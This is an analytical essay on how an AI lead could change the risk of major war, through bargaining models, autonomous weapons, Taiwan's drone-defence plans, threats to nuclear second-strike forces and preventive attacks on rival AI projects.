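A state could use an AI lead to take territory or to stop others from taking it, so the effect on the risk of war depends on what the state wants. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND make this point in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, which appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in July 2025. They argue that a lead would result in a war of aggression only if it was decisive, rivals could not catch up in time, and the state that held it had goals that called for force. A lead held by states that defend existing borders could make war less likely by deterring states that want to change them.

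Burdette and his co-authors describe six pathways from AI to major war, two of which start with a state that sees a new opportunity. According to RAND's summary of their article, AI could give that state a large military or economic advantage, or it could reduce the casualties and material losses of war, making aggression look easier. The other four pathways are preventive war, domestic upheaval, accidents and bad advice from machines. Burdette and his co-authors think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because nuclear weapons would still deter aggression and leaders would usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them.

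### The argument in the bargaining model

Suppose a revisionist state holds 0.4 of a disputed good and a status-quo state holds 0.6. Each would win a war with probability 0.5, and each would lose 0.15 by fighting, even if it won. The revisionist state can expect 0.35 from war (0.5 − 0.15), less than the 0.4 it already holds, so it stays at peace. The table shows what happens when AI helps one side.

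| Effect of AI | Revisionist's chance of winning | Revisionist's cost of war | Value of war to the revisionist (holds 0.4) | Value of war to the status-quo state (holds 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Revisionist fights better | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Revisionist fights more cheaply | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Status-quo state fights better | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.75 |

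A higher chance of winning or smaller losses from fighting would make the revisionist's threat credible, but war would remain avoidable. If its chance of winning rises to 0.7, both sides prefer any settlement that gives it between 0.55 and 0.85 of the disputed stakes to war. If instead its losses from fighting fall to 0.05, the range is 0.45 to 0.65. We should therefore expect a revisionist with an AI lead to make new demands before it goes to war.

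The status-quo state may refuse those demands because it does not know about the lead. If it still thinks the odds are even, it will believe war is worth only 0.35 to the revisionist and treat a demand for 0.55 as a bluff. The revisionist could show what its AI can do, but that might help the other side prepare. A cyber weapon, for example, may stop working once the enemy knows which flaw it exploits.

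The lead doesn't have to be decisive in this example. The revisionist is willing to fight once its chance of winning exceeds 0.55, only five points higher than before. But if war would do it damage worth 0.5, as a war between nuclear powers easily might, it needs a chance above 0.9. Burdette and his co-authors' condition therefore fits much better for great powers that can destroy each other than for a great power facing a small neighbour.

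Their condition about catching up is harder to apply, because a short lead can be more dangerous than a permanent one. Suppose the revisionist has a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year, but only an even chance from next year on. If the disputed good is worth 1 a year and war costs 0.15 a year, attacking now is worth 5 × (0.7 − 0.15) = 2.75 over five years. The status-quo state can offer the whole good this year, but once the lead has gone it will return to the old division, which gives the revisionist 0.4 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the revisionist attacks. If the lead were permanent, the status-quo state could keep the peace by conceding 0.55 every year.

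A revisionist state with an AI lead of a few months would be tempted to attack only if it could win the war before the lead ran out. A short lead in software is of little use to a state that needs years to build landing ships. Mearsheimer's work on conventional deterrence suggests that attackers usually want a rapid victory, and Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* casts doubt on whether a partial advantage in AI would make war easy or a rapid victory predictable.

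When the status-quo state has the lead, peace depends on it not wanting more. War is now worth 0.75 to it, more than the 0.6 it holds, so it could gain by attacking. It could also simply demand more, because the revisionist would rather give up everything than fight.

Let v be how much the status-quo state values a unit of its rival's share relative to a unit of its own. War is then worth 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v) − 0.15 to it, which is more than the 0.6 it already has only when v is above about 0.58. So if it values its rival's territory less than about 58 per cent as much as its own, it will not attack even with a nine-in-ten chance of victory. For the United States and Canada, v has been close to zero for most of the past century.

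A state can also use force while accepting every border. The American attack on Venezuela in January 2026 removed a president without annexing any land. If a state that defends the territorial status quo holds an AI lead, its neighbours may therefore feel reassured about their borders but not about their governments.

### Would robots make leaders readier to fight?

The third row of the table assumes that AI cuts the revisionist's cost of war by two-thirds. Some armed forces hope for savings of this kind. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* reports that the Russian military wants unmanned systems to replace soldiers rather than support them, and expects them to be cheap. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis* (2020) suggests that much of the saving might come from staffing, because a remotely piloted drone needs a large rotating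 team of trained pilots and operators and an autonomous one does not.

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND doctoral dissertation, uses a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country to examine whether autonomous weapons would make war more likely. In the model, these weapons can increase the risk of war by improving a state's chances of success, reducing the economic costs of war, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, but each would make America's competitors slightly more willing to attack a third country.

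The dissertation recommends that the United States use the technology to improve its chances of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, rather than reduce the economic costs of fighting. An attacker is more likely to believe the United States will defend a distant country if American forces can get ready cheaply and would probably win.

It also tested whether using robots would make the Russian public more supportive of a hypothetical military intervention. Robots had no significant effect, and moral arguments influenced support the most. This is some evidence against the idea that people back wars more readily when machines do the fighting, but the effect may have been too small for the study to detect. The paper was submitted in August 2023, three years before its publication, so it cannot reflect what Russians have since learned about drones in Ukraine.

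The result applies less to Russia's leaders, who did not need public approval to invade Ukraine in 2022. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, a biased leader already gives little weight to the soldiers who would die, so replacing them with robots would hardly change his calculation. Robots should make more difference to a leader who would lose office over heavy casualties. If so, they may increase elected governments' freedom to use force more than dictators'.

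Unmanned weapons can also make a crisis easier to end, because a government that is more willing to send drones may also be more willing to accept their loss. In the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals responding to simulated crises escalated less when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

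A war between robotic armies may not be cheap, because it could last longer. Each side would have to replace the machines it lost, and might be able to do so for as long as its factories kept running. A leader who was losing machines instead of soldiers would also be under less pressure to make peace. A war that costs 0.10 a year and ends after eighteen months costs 0.15 in total. If robots halve the yearly cost but the war lasts four years, the total rises to 0.20. A leader who foresaw this would be less willing to start the war than before, but many leaders have expected their wars to be short.

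RAND's finding that AI could let a state field a larger force for less money does not contradict this, because it concerns the price of two forces before a war. The cost of the war itself also depends on what the enemy builds. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) asks whether machines will make conflict "costless" in human terms or whether the logic of war will still require human sacrifice. The war in Ukraine so far supports the second possibility, since both armies use enormous numbers of drones and have still suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties. But people have piloted most of those drones, and infantry have had to hold the ground, so the war has not yet tested an army made up mainly of autonomous machines.

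### Taiwan

Taiwan is where an AI lead could most directly affect peace between great powers. AI could help China invade or help Taiwan resist, and the United States might join the fighting.

Under its "Hellscape" plan for using AI to resist an invasion, Taiwan would flood the strait with cheap air, surface and underwater drones as a Chinese fleet set out. China would probably jam the links between the drones and their operators. Infobae's *China se enfrentaría a un “paisaje infernal” en una guerra por Taiwán* (2026), a translation of an article from *The Economist*, explains that the drones could keep operating without those links by using inertial navigation, image recognition of ships, or onboard AI that chooses targets, evades countermeasures and coordinates attacks.

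Accounts differ on what the plan could achieve. Hindustan Times' *See the Drone ‘Hellscape’ That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China* describes it as an attempt to halt the Chinese fleet and keep American forces out of the war. According to Infobae, the drones would increase China's losses and give American ships and aircraft time to arrive, but would not stop an invasion. If Infobae is right, Taiwan still needs the United States to fight.

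American planners long assumed that an attacker needed three times the defender's firepower to win. After watching the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, they now put the figure at 20 or even 30 times, according to Infobae. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because neither war involved landing a large army from the sea and the planners are judging a strategy they support. If the numbers are even roughly right, the change favours the defender and is far larger than the five points that made the revisionist willing to fight in the example above.

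Taiwan does not have most of these drones yet. Its military wants more than 200,000 aerial drones and 1,300 drone boats, and in August 2026 it got a special budget of $7 billion over six years. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, thinks that is enough time to build a drone industry and make the plan work. But she and her co-author Molly Campbell expect China to protect its fleet with fighter patrols, jammers and decoys. Decoys are a natural defence against drones that choose their targets from images. *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (Chao and Bresnick, 2026) points out that Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, but its own armed forces have barely begun to adopt AI.

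The six-year schedule could give China a reason to attack early, since an invasion may be harder in 2032 than it is now. A slow shift is safer than a sudden one only if the rising side can make concessions each year. Taiwan can promise not to declare independence, but it cannot give up part of its sovereignty every year. American and Taiwanese commanders nevertheless think China is unlikely to attack before the end of the decade.

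China is also working on AI for an invasion. In September 2026 a Chinese company called BladeAI put a three-minute simulation of an attack on Taiwan on its website, where Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations found it. *48 Hours to Decide the Battle*, in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, relays a description from *The Telegraph*. The software ranks an early-warning radar station as the most important target, followed by nine Patriot air-defence batteries and two air bases. It then assigns aircraft and missiles to each target and compares a cautious, an aggressive and a balanced plan. The plan it rates best, the balanced one, would destroy 80 per cent of the Patriot batteries and damage the runways at both bases. It estimates that after about 48 hours China would have 32 air units left and Taiwan six.

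The simulation leaves out cyberattacks and American and Japanese forces, any of which could change the result. Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies suggests that the narrow scope may be deliberate, if the software is for training officers rather than planning an invasion. The company reportedly sold it to at least one Chinese military academy. Because the company had an incentive to make its product look impressive, the simulation is better evidence that China's armed forces want AI for targeting than that they could win in two days.

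Much of what would decide an invasion of Taiwan has little to do with AI. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, points to civilian ferries that China has modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, equipment for landing troops without a port, dozens of hardened air bases and a rapidly growing missile force. McVann (2026), by contrast, argues in *The Three Nevers* that China would have to do three things no armed force has ever done to take Taiwan. Even if AI made Chinese missiles more accurate, an army would still have to cross the strait and receive supplies ashore.

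China's prospects of taking Taiwan also depend on whether the United States would intervene. During a visit to Beijing in May 2026, Trump questioned the point of fighting so far from home and said he would use arms sales to Taiwan as a bargaining chip. Infobae reports that he then delayed a $14 billion arms package that Congress had approved in January. Suppose China thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of taking Taiwan if the United States stays out and a 30 per cent chance if the United States fights. If China thinks American intervention is 70 per cent likely, it would estimate its overall chance at 45 per cent. If it thinks intervention is only 40 per cent likely, that estimate rises to 60 per cent. A change in Beijing's view of one president could therefore matter as much as several years of progress in military AI.

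### Would rivals trust a dominant status-quo power?

An AI lead held by a status-quo state is stabilising only if its rivals believe that the state accepts the status quo. The United States has made this harder to believe by announcing that it wants to dominate. In January 2025 Trump signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and that July his administration released an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a strategy to secure American "military AI dominance". By contrast, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on it.

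These statements are weak evidence of what either government would do with a lead. American officials may mostly mean market share when they speak of "dominance", since the 2025 order also mentions prosperity and human flourishing. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in calling for AI to be shared, and China's armed forces still aim to match or surpass America's. But talk of dominance is unlikely to reassure a Chinese government that already suspects the United States of trying to contain it.

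In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure its rivals. They focus on the extreme case of a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a state get its way in every field indefinitely. They doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, but rivals might still fear that it will. The United States would then have to convince them that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival.

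A state's behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would act with a large AI lead, because it would face far fewer constraints and its officials might become more ambitious once dominance was within reach.

A costly signal works poorly in this situation unless it takes away something an aggressive state would need, as Gorbachev's troop cuts did. Suppose a restrained state values being left alone until it has the advantage at 10, while an aggressive state, which plans to use the advantage against its rivals, values it at 50. If the restrained state is willing to give up 9 to prove its good intentions, the aggressive state will be willing to give up 9 as well.

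Patell and Guest consider it more promising to penalize a state for breaking its word. The United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it attacked. In the bargaining example, the status-quo state would gain 0.15 by going to war, so a deposit worth more than 0.15 would deter it. But if AI raised its chance of winning from 0.9 to 1 and cut its cost of war to 0.02, war would be worth 0.98 and the deposit would have to exceed 0.38. Rapid economic growth from AI could also make the deposit trivial by the time it was needed to deter an attack.

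The United States could instead build AI systems that cannot or will not help threaten another country's survival. But developers cannot yet make their systems refuse requests reliably, and rivals would need to know that the United States had no secret system without this restriction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes building limits into the chips themselves. It separates a guarantee that AI will not significantly change the balance of power from one that it will not threaten other states' sovereignty, particularly by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A status-quo state could give the sovereignty guarantee and still keep a lead large enough to defend its allies. However, Patell and Guest cite an estimate that developing the technology for such chips may take several years.

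They are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that is unsure what it faces. The rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other governments. If it gives the first a 50 per cent chance, and each of the others a 50 per cent chance if the ones before it come true, it sees a 12.5 per cent chance of the outcome it fears. Reassurance that lowers the chance of the United States using its advantage this way to 25 per cent would halve the overall risk to about 6 per cent. That may be enough even if the rival still does not trust the United States. The assurances also need to last only until the rival catches up.

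The type of lead matters too. A drone boat that can sink a ferry in the Taiwan Strait does not threaten the government in Beijing, but an American lead in every military use of AI might, especially if China believed it could no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons.

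## Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

A state with a large AI lead might defeat a nuclear-armed rival's army and still not dare to conquer the country, because the losing government could use its second-strike capability to destroy some of the victor's cities. To make conquest safe, AI would have to let a state destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or intercept nearly all of those the rival launched. Both look very difficult. Even if no first strike would succeed, AI could still raise the risk of nuclear war by making states less confident that they could retaliate.

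### From wrestling match to auction

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nuclear weapons were revolutionary mainly because a state could use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Fearon builds on this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on its armed forces, its economy and its allies. War was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the prize. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid.

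Suppose a strong state would gain 10 if its weaker rival gave way, and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1 per cent. The weaker state is defending its independence, which it values at 200, and would also lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It should accept a risk of up to 200 ÷ 1,200, or about 17 per cent. The weaker state can therefore hold out at risks the stronger state should not accept, whatever the balance of tanks and aircraft.

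The weaker side wins this auction only because it has more at stake. If both sides care intensely, both may keep bidding. Fearon thinks the risk of nuclear war is highest in such disputes, and gives Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as examples.

North Korea is his main example of what nuclear weapons can do for a weak state. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's. Without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, he argues, it would be almost helpless against a determined great power, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, adds that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet can do little to coerce it on matters it cares about. A country made richer by AI would face the same limit in trying to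 coerce a nuclear-armed state.

Nuclear weapons probably make North Korea's regime safer, but we cannot tell from this case how much. Nobody had invaded the country in the half-century before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had a treaty with China and, as Fearon notes, could bombard Seoul with conventional weapons.

### Destroying every weapon at once

To disarm a rival in a first strike, an attacker would have to find the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads, and destroy them almost simultaneously. The attacker might also try to disable the command network so that surviving units never received an order to fire.

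Even a small failure rate would be disastrous for the attacker. If a rival has 100 separate targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per target, it rises to about 90 per cent. This assumes that failures are independent, but one software flaw could spare dozens of launchers. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation against the real targets, so it would have no good way to learn how likely it was to succeed.

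Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and low-frequency sound travels far but gets distorted on the way. Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might pick out faint traces of a submarine by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of its wake. The US Office of Naval Research has built ocean datasets in the hope of training software to track submarines better than people can. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that if AI could reliably find submarines, states would be less confident that they could retaliate.

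The owner of the submarines would respond, perhaps by jamming sensors, playing recordings of a submarine from decoys, or keeping its boats in waters it can defend. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could do the same in Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. The searcher would also need enormous numbers of sensors, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that these depend on better batteries and smaller electronics as well as on AI. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

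Mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles, look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China has paraded many of its launchers through Beijing. Software trained on such material could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search.

But the launcher can move after the attacker spots it. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile arrives half an hour later, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to ten minutes would reduce that area by almost nine-tenths, so faster processing would help the attacker a lot. The defender can make its launchers drive faster, hide them in tunnels or under netting, or add decoys. These measures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's. A commander could also choose routes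 by tossing a coin, and as Fearon points out, no computer could predict the result without information it can't get.

The command network is harder to assess because the main threat to it is a cyberattack, and outsiders know little about either side's capabilities. The American network has more than 150 systems. States can isolate the most important ones from outside networks, add backups and use printed codes. An attacker could not safely test its software on the real network, since the test might look like the start of a war. If an attack did cut communications, the effect would probably be temporary, and some forces have instructions for what to do without them. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander would open after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

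Fearon concludes that AI, from current models to superintelligence, is unlikely to give any state high confidence that a disarming strike would succeed. His one exception is AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders. He considers this fanciful, but doesn't know what could be done about it.

### Is the task impossible or only very hard?

Edward Geist of RAND goes further than Fearon. According to Fearon's summary, Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that decoys may make finding every nuclear weapon too hard for any computer. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's view that AI-aided deception could therefore preserve nuclear deterrence.

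An army in a conventional war can manage by finding only some of its targets, but an attacker that missed 30 per cent of a rival's nuclear launchers would face catastrophe. The argument that decoys can protect a force is therefore much stronger for nuclear weapons. It still assumes that the defender uses enough good decoys, and Winter-Levy is not sure he would call the attacker's problem intractable.

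Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the opposing case before the recent advances in AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that states had protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening and hiding them, but that accurate missiles were making hardening less effective and better sensors were making hiding less effective. AI could speed up the second trend. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to build more precise missiles and systems that locate submarines and mobile launchers. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale says that doing this would take a large AI lead.

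Some of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Pimpale requires an attacker to destroy almost all of the rival's weapons and avoid unacceptable damage, whereas Fearon asks whether an attacker could rule out any real possibility of retaliation. The rest is about how quickly military technology could advance. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that states have kept their deterrents safe because technology advanced slowly enough for them to respond, and that AI could push one state's military research decades ahead of its rivals'.

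Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, accept part of this argument. They expect second-strike forces to survive if AI develops gradually, because each advance in finding weapons will prompt new ways of hiding them. But if AI advances faster than states can adapt, there could be dangerous periods. They think the hardest advance to notice would be software that makes better use of data a state already collects. A rival would see thousands of new sensors in the ocean but might not know that its enemy had learned to read old satellite images better.

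Even then, the state with the lead would have to deploy the technology and persuade its leaders to rely on it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, but it had few bombs at first, so this is weak evidence of what a leader would do if a first strike looked promising.

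Much of this debate is about things that nobody has observed:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for part of the Cold War | Historical research |
| Machine learning speeds up the analysis of satellite images | Current American practice |
| AI could greatly reduce the search area for mobile launchers | Argument from existing uses of AI |
| AI could make the oceans transparent | Conjecture |
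| No computer could see through enough good decoys | Theory about what computers can solve |
| Leaders would refuse to gamble on an untested first strike | Judgement |

The Cold War offers evidence for both sides of the argument. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Yet in Winter-Levy's account, the United States could never track them well enough for a disarming strike, which shows that a deterrent can survive years of much greater vulnerability.

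### Stopping the missiles

A near-perfect defence would have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them within half an hour. If a rival launched 300 warheads, a defence that stopped 99 per cent of them would let about three through. To have an even chance of stopping them all, it would need a nearly 99.8 per cent chance of stopping each one.

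AI could improve missile defense by predicting trajectories faster and helping design lighter interceptors. It might also learn to tell warheads from decoys, but it would need good data on the rival's decoys, and the rival can hide or falsify that data during its missile tests. Decoys are also often cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy reports that the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

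A rival can also use missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons that bypass missile defences. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and Fearon thinks American missile defence was part of the reason. He adds that a state facing a perfect shield could try to smuggle small weapons into its rival's territory. A missile shield would therefore not be enough to undo deterrence unless the state that built it could also stop weapons delivered in other ways.

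Defence looks more useful if it only has to stop the warheads that survive a first strike. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, a first strike destroys 95 per cent of them, and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the remaining 15. On average 1.5 would get through, and there would be about a one-in-five chance that none did. Neither the strike nor the defence is close to perfect here, so asking whether each could succeed alone understates the danger. But if the rival aimed its surviving warheads at cities, the attacker would still have about a four-in-five chance of losing at least one city.

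### When partial success is dangerous

Winter-Levy describes a disagreement among strategists about whether destroying most of a rival's arsenal would be worth anything. According to the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would be almost pointless, because the other 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", long a part of American policy, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

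In the auction example, damage limitation raises the risk of nuclear war that the strong state should accept. If AI reduced that state's losses in such a war from 1,000 to 100, the state should accept a risk of up to 10 ÷ 110, or about 9 per cent. The weaker state would still outbid it at 17 per cent. If AI reduced those losses to 40, the strong state should accept up to 20 per cent and would win the auction. A state could therefore gain bargaining power without being able to disarm its rival, but only if it cut its own losses very sharply and trusted its estimate of them.

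*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, Institute for Law & AI, 2025) poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to win the race to AGI. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world. If it threatens deterrence, other countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. They may take those risks even if the threat to their weapons turns out to be small, since they have to prepare before they can be sure.

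One response is to build more weapons. A state that expects to lose 90 per cent of its warheads in an attack needs ten for every one it wants to have left. An arsenal that size would look very threatening to a rival that did not share the state's fears, which is another example of the security dilemma. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, and China is enlarging its own arsenal, though AI is at most one reason for that build-up.

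Other responses make accidents more likely. A government can drive its missile launchers faster, cut communications that an enemy might intercept, or give local commanders authority to fire. It can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. That protects the missiles from a first strike, but it leaves only minutes to find out whether the warning is real.

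In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. A false alarm is much harder to dismiss if an attack already seems likely. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the daily chance to one in 1,000, the same alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real.

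AI could improve warning systems by combining more data. The nuclear scholar Austin Long wrote, for a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), that using it would probably add only a modest risk of false alarms compared with today's semi-automated systems. But developers would have to train the software mostly on simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real ones. Faster analysis helps only if leaders use the extra minutes to check the warning. Participants at the same meeting argued that slow decisions can calm a crisis, because they leave time for diplomacy.

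Each side may also fear that the other will strike first out of the same fear. Suppose a state loses 100 if its rival strikes first, 80 if it strikes first, and nothing if neither attacks. It should strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 80 per cent. If AI lets both states destroy more of each other's weapons, so that a state that strikes first loses only 40, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. Neither state would gain from the war, but each knows that its rival's threshold has fallen too, and so has reason to think an attack more likely.

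Fearon considers this kind of crisis more likely to lead to nuclear war than a planned first strike in peacetime. The danger is greatest if the weaker side believes it must use its weapons or lose them. Its attack would be preemptive, as defined earlier, even if that side had no hope of winning.

### Beliefs about AI

In these crises, a government acts on what it believes AI can do. Horowitz argues that the nuclear risks a state accepts depend mainly on how confident it is in its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that trusts its submarines has little reason to automate its warning or launch systems, but one that fears losing its leaders or missiles in the first few minutes may accept a less reliable system because it is faster. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate than the United States.

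The Soviet Union did something similar with Perimeter, a partly automated system that would allow a nuclear launch if an attack killed the leadership. Accounts differ on exactly how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Long traces it partly to Soviet politics, because the country had no clear line of succession and its civilian leaders did not trust the armed forces enough to let commanders decide whether to launch. Horowitz also expects autocrats to be more willing than elected leaders to automate, because software cannot disobey or join a coup.

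Horowitz expects states to misjudge AI in different ways over time. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first. After accidents and disappointments they may trust it too little, even as it improves. Their expectations should become more accurate as they gain experience. He considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because a government might rely on a poor warning system, or overrate its surveillance and take more chances in a crisis.

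Some evidence for the first stage comes from outside the nuclear field. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who monitored a system with help from a very reliable but imperfect computer did worse than people without one. They missed events that the computer did not flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Military caution could prevent such mistakes, since armed forces want nuclear weapons to work and to stay under control. Horowitz accepts that there is not yet enough evidence to say how AI will affect nuclear stability, so his account is a set of predictions.

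American reluctance to automate fits his theory. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons does too, but Russia's weaker conventional forces could also explain it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, says that the United States, Russia and China have not agreed on what human control means in practice. States that fear for their deterrents have the most reason to refuse limits on automation.

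A US claim that its AI could find every Chinese launcher could be dangerous even if it were false. China might put its forces on higher alert, and an American president who believed the claim might take more risks over Taiwan. Lalwani recommends that governments be careful when they talk about racing to build a decisive weapon, and that they check their own nuclear networks for flaws that advanced AI could exploit.

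## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI lead?

A government that thinks a rival's AI will soon leave it defenceless has the usual motive for preventive war. But attacking a nuclear-armed rival would be extremely risky, and most of the specialists discussed here think a war over AI is unlikely. Covert sabotage seems more plausible, because it requires fewer resources and the attacker may hope to escape blame.

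### What an attack would have to achieve

Let r be the amount by which an attack would lower the chance of the rival gaining a decisive lead, L the harm that such a lead would do to the attacker, and K the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if

r × L > K

Suppose leaders put the harm from a rival's decisive lead at 100 and the harm from a major war at 500. These numbers, like the others in the table, are invented.

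| Situation | Chance of a decisive lead without an attack | Chance after an attack | Benefit of attacking | Chance of a major war | Cost of attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders doubt that AI will be decisive | 40% | 20% | 20 | 10% | 50 | Wait |
| Leaders are almost sure that it will be | 90% | 30% | 60 | 10% | 50 | Attack |
| They are almost sure, but the rival has many data centres | 90% | 75% | 15 | 10% | 50 | Wait |
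| Leaders have doubts, but can sabotage one project covertly | 40% | 36% | 4 | 0.5% | 2.5 | Attack |

Sabotage achieves very little in this example, but it is still worthwhile because the risk of war is so small. But that risk adds up with repetition, and twenty such operations would carry almost the same chance of a major war as one open attack.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine what makes preventive war more or less likely and apply this to three scenarios involving AGI. They assume that rapid technical progress continues and ask what the political consequences would be. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced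 AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

A state that is ahead in AI would be more likely to attack than one that is behind. The state behind would have to attack a strong rival before anyone knew whether AGI would work. A state that already had AGI would know what it could do, could see its advantage coming to an end, and might have less to fear from retaliation. Suppose it values its monopoly at 40, and an attack would cut the chance of a rival catching up from 90 to 40 per cent. The attack is then worth 20. If the state would lose 500 in a major war, a 10 per cent risk of war is an expected loss of 50, so it would not attack. If AGI gave it defences that reduced the loss from war to 150, the expected loss would be only 15, and it would attack. AI is unlikely to offer that much protection against nuclear weapons, so the state should be much less tempted to attack a rival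 that has them.

### What leaders believe about AI

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that the AI race can lead to war only if AI gives leaders a new reason to use force and deterrence fails. Both conditions depend on what leaders expect AI to do, so he thinks their beliefs matter more than how quickly AGI is really approaching. Enthusiasts have claimed that AGI could provide irresistible offensive weapons, invulnerability to attack, explosive economic growth, or the ability to manipulate a rival's political system. A leader who believed any of these claims, even a false one, might see second place as a threat to the state's survival.

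Burdette and Demelash ask whether the AI race makes war more likely, and the newsletter Import AI sums up their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It points out that this creates a dilemma for experts who advise governments. If they explain how powerful AI could become, they may make an attack more likely, but if they keep quiet, governments will be unprepared.

A little evidence from exercises suggests that such beliefs influence people's advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an "AGI". Those who thought that the first state to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Real officials might be more cautious because, unlike the participants,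 they would have to live with the consequences.

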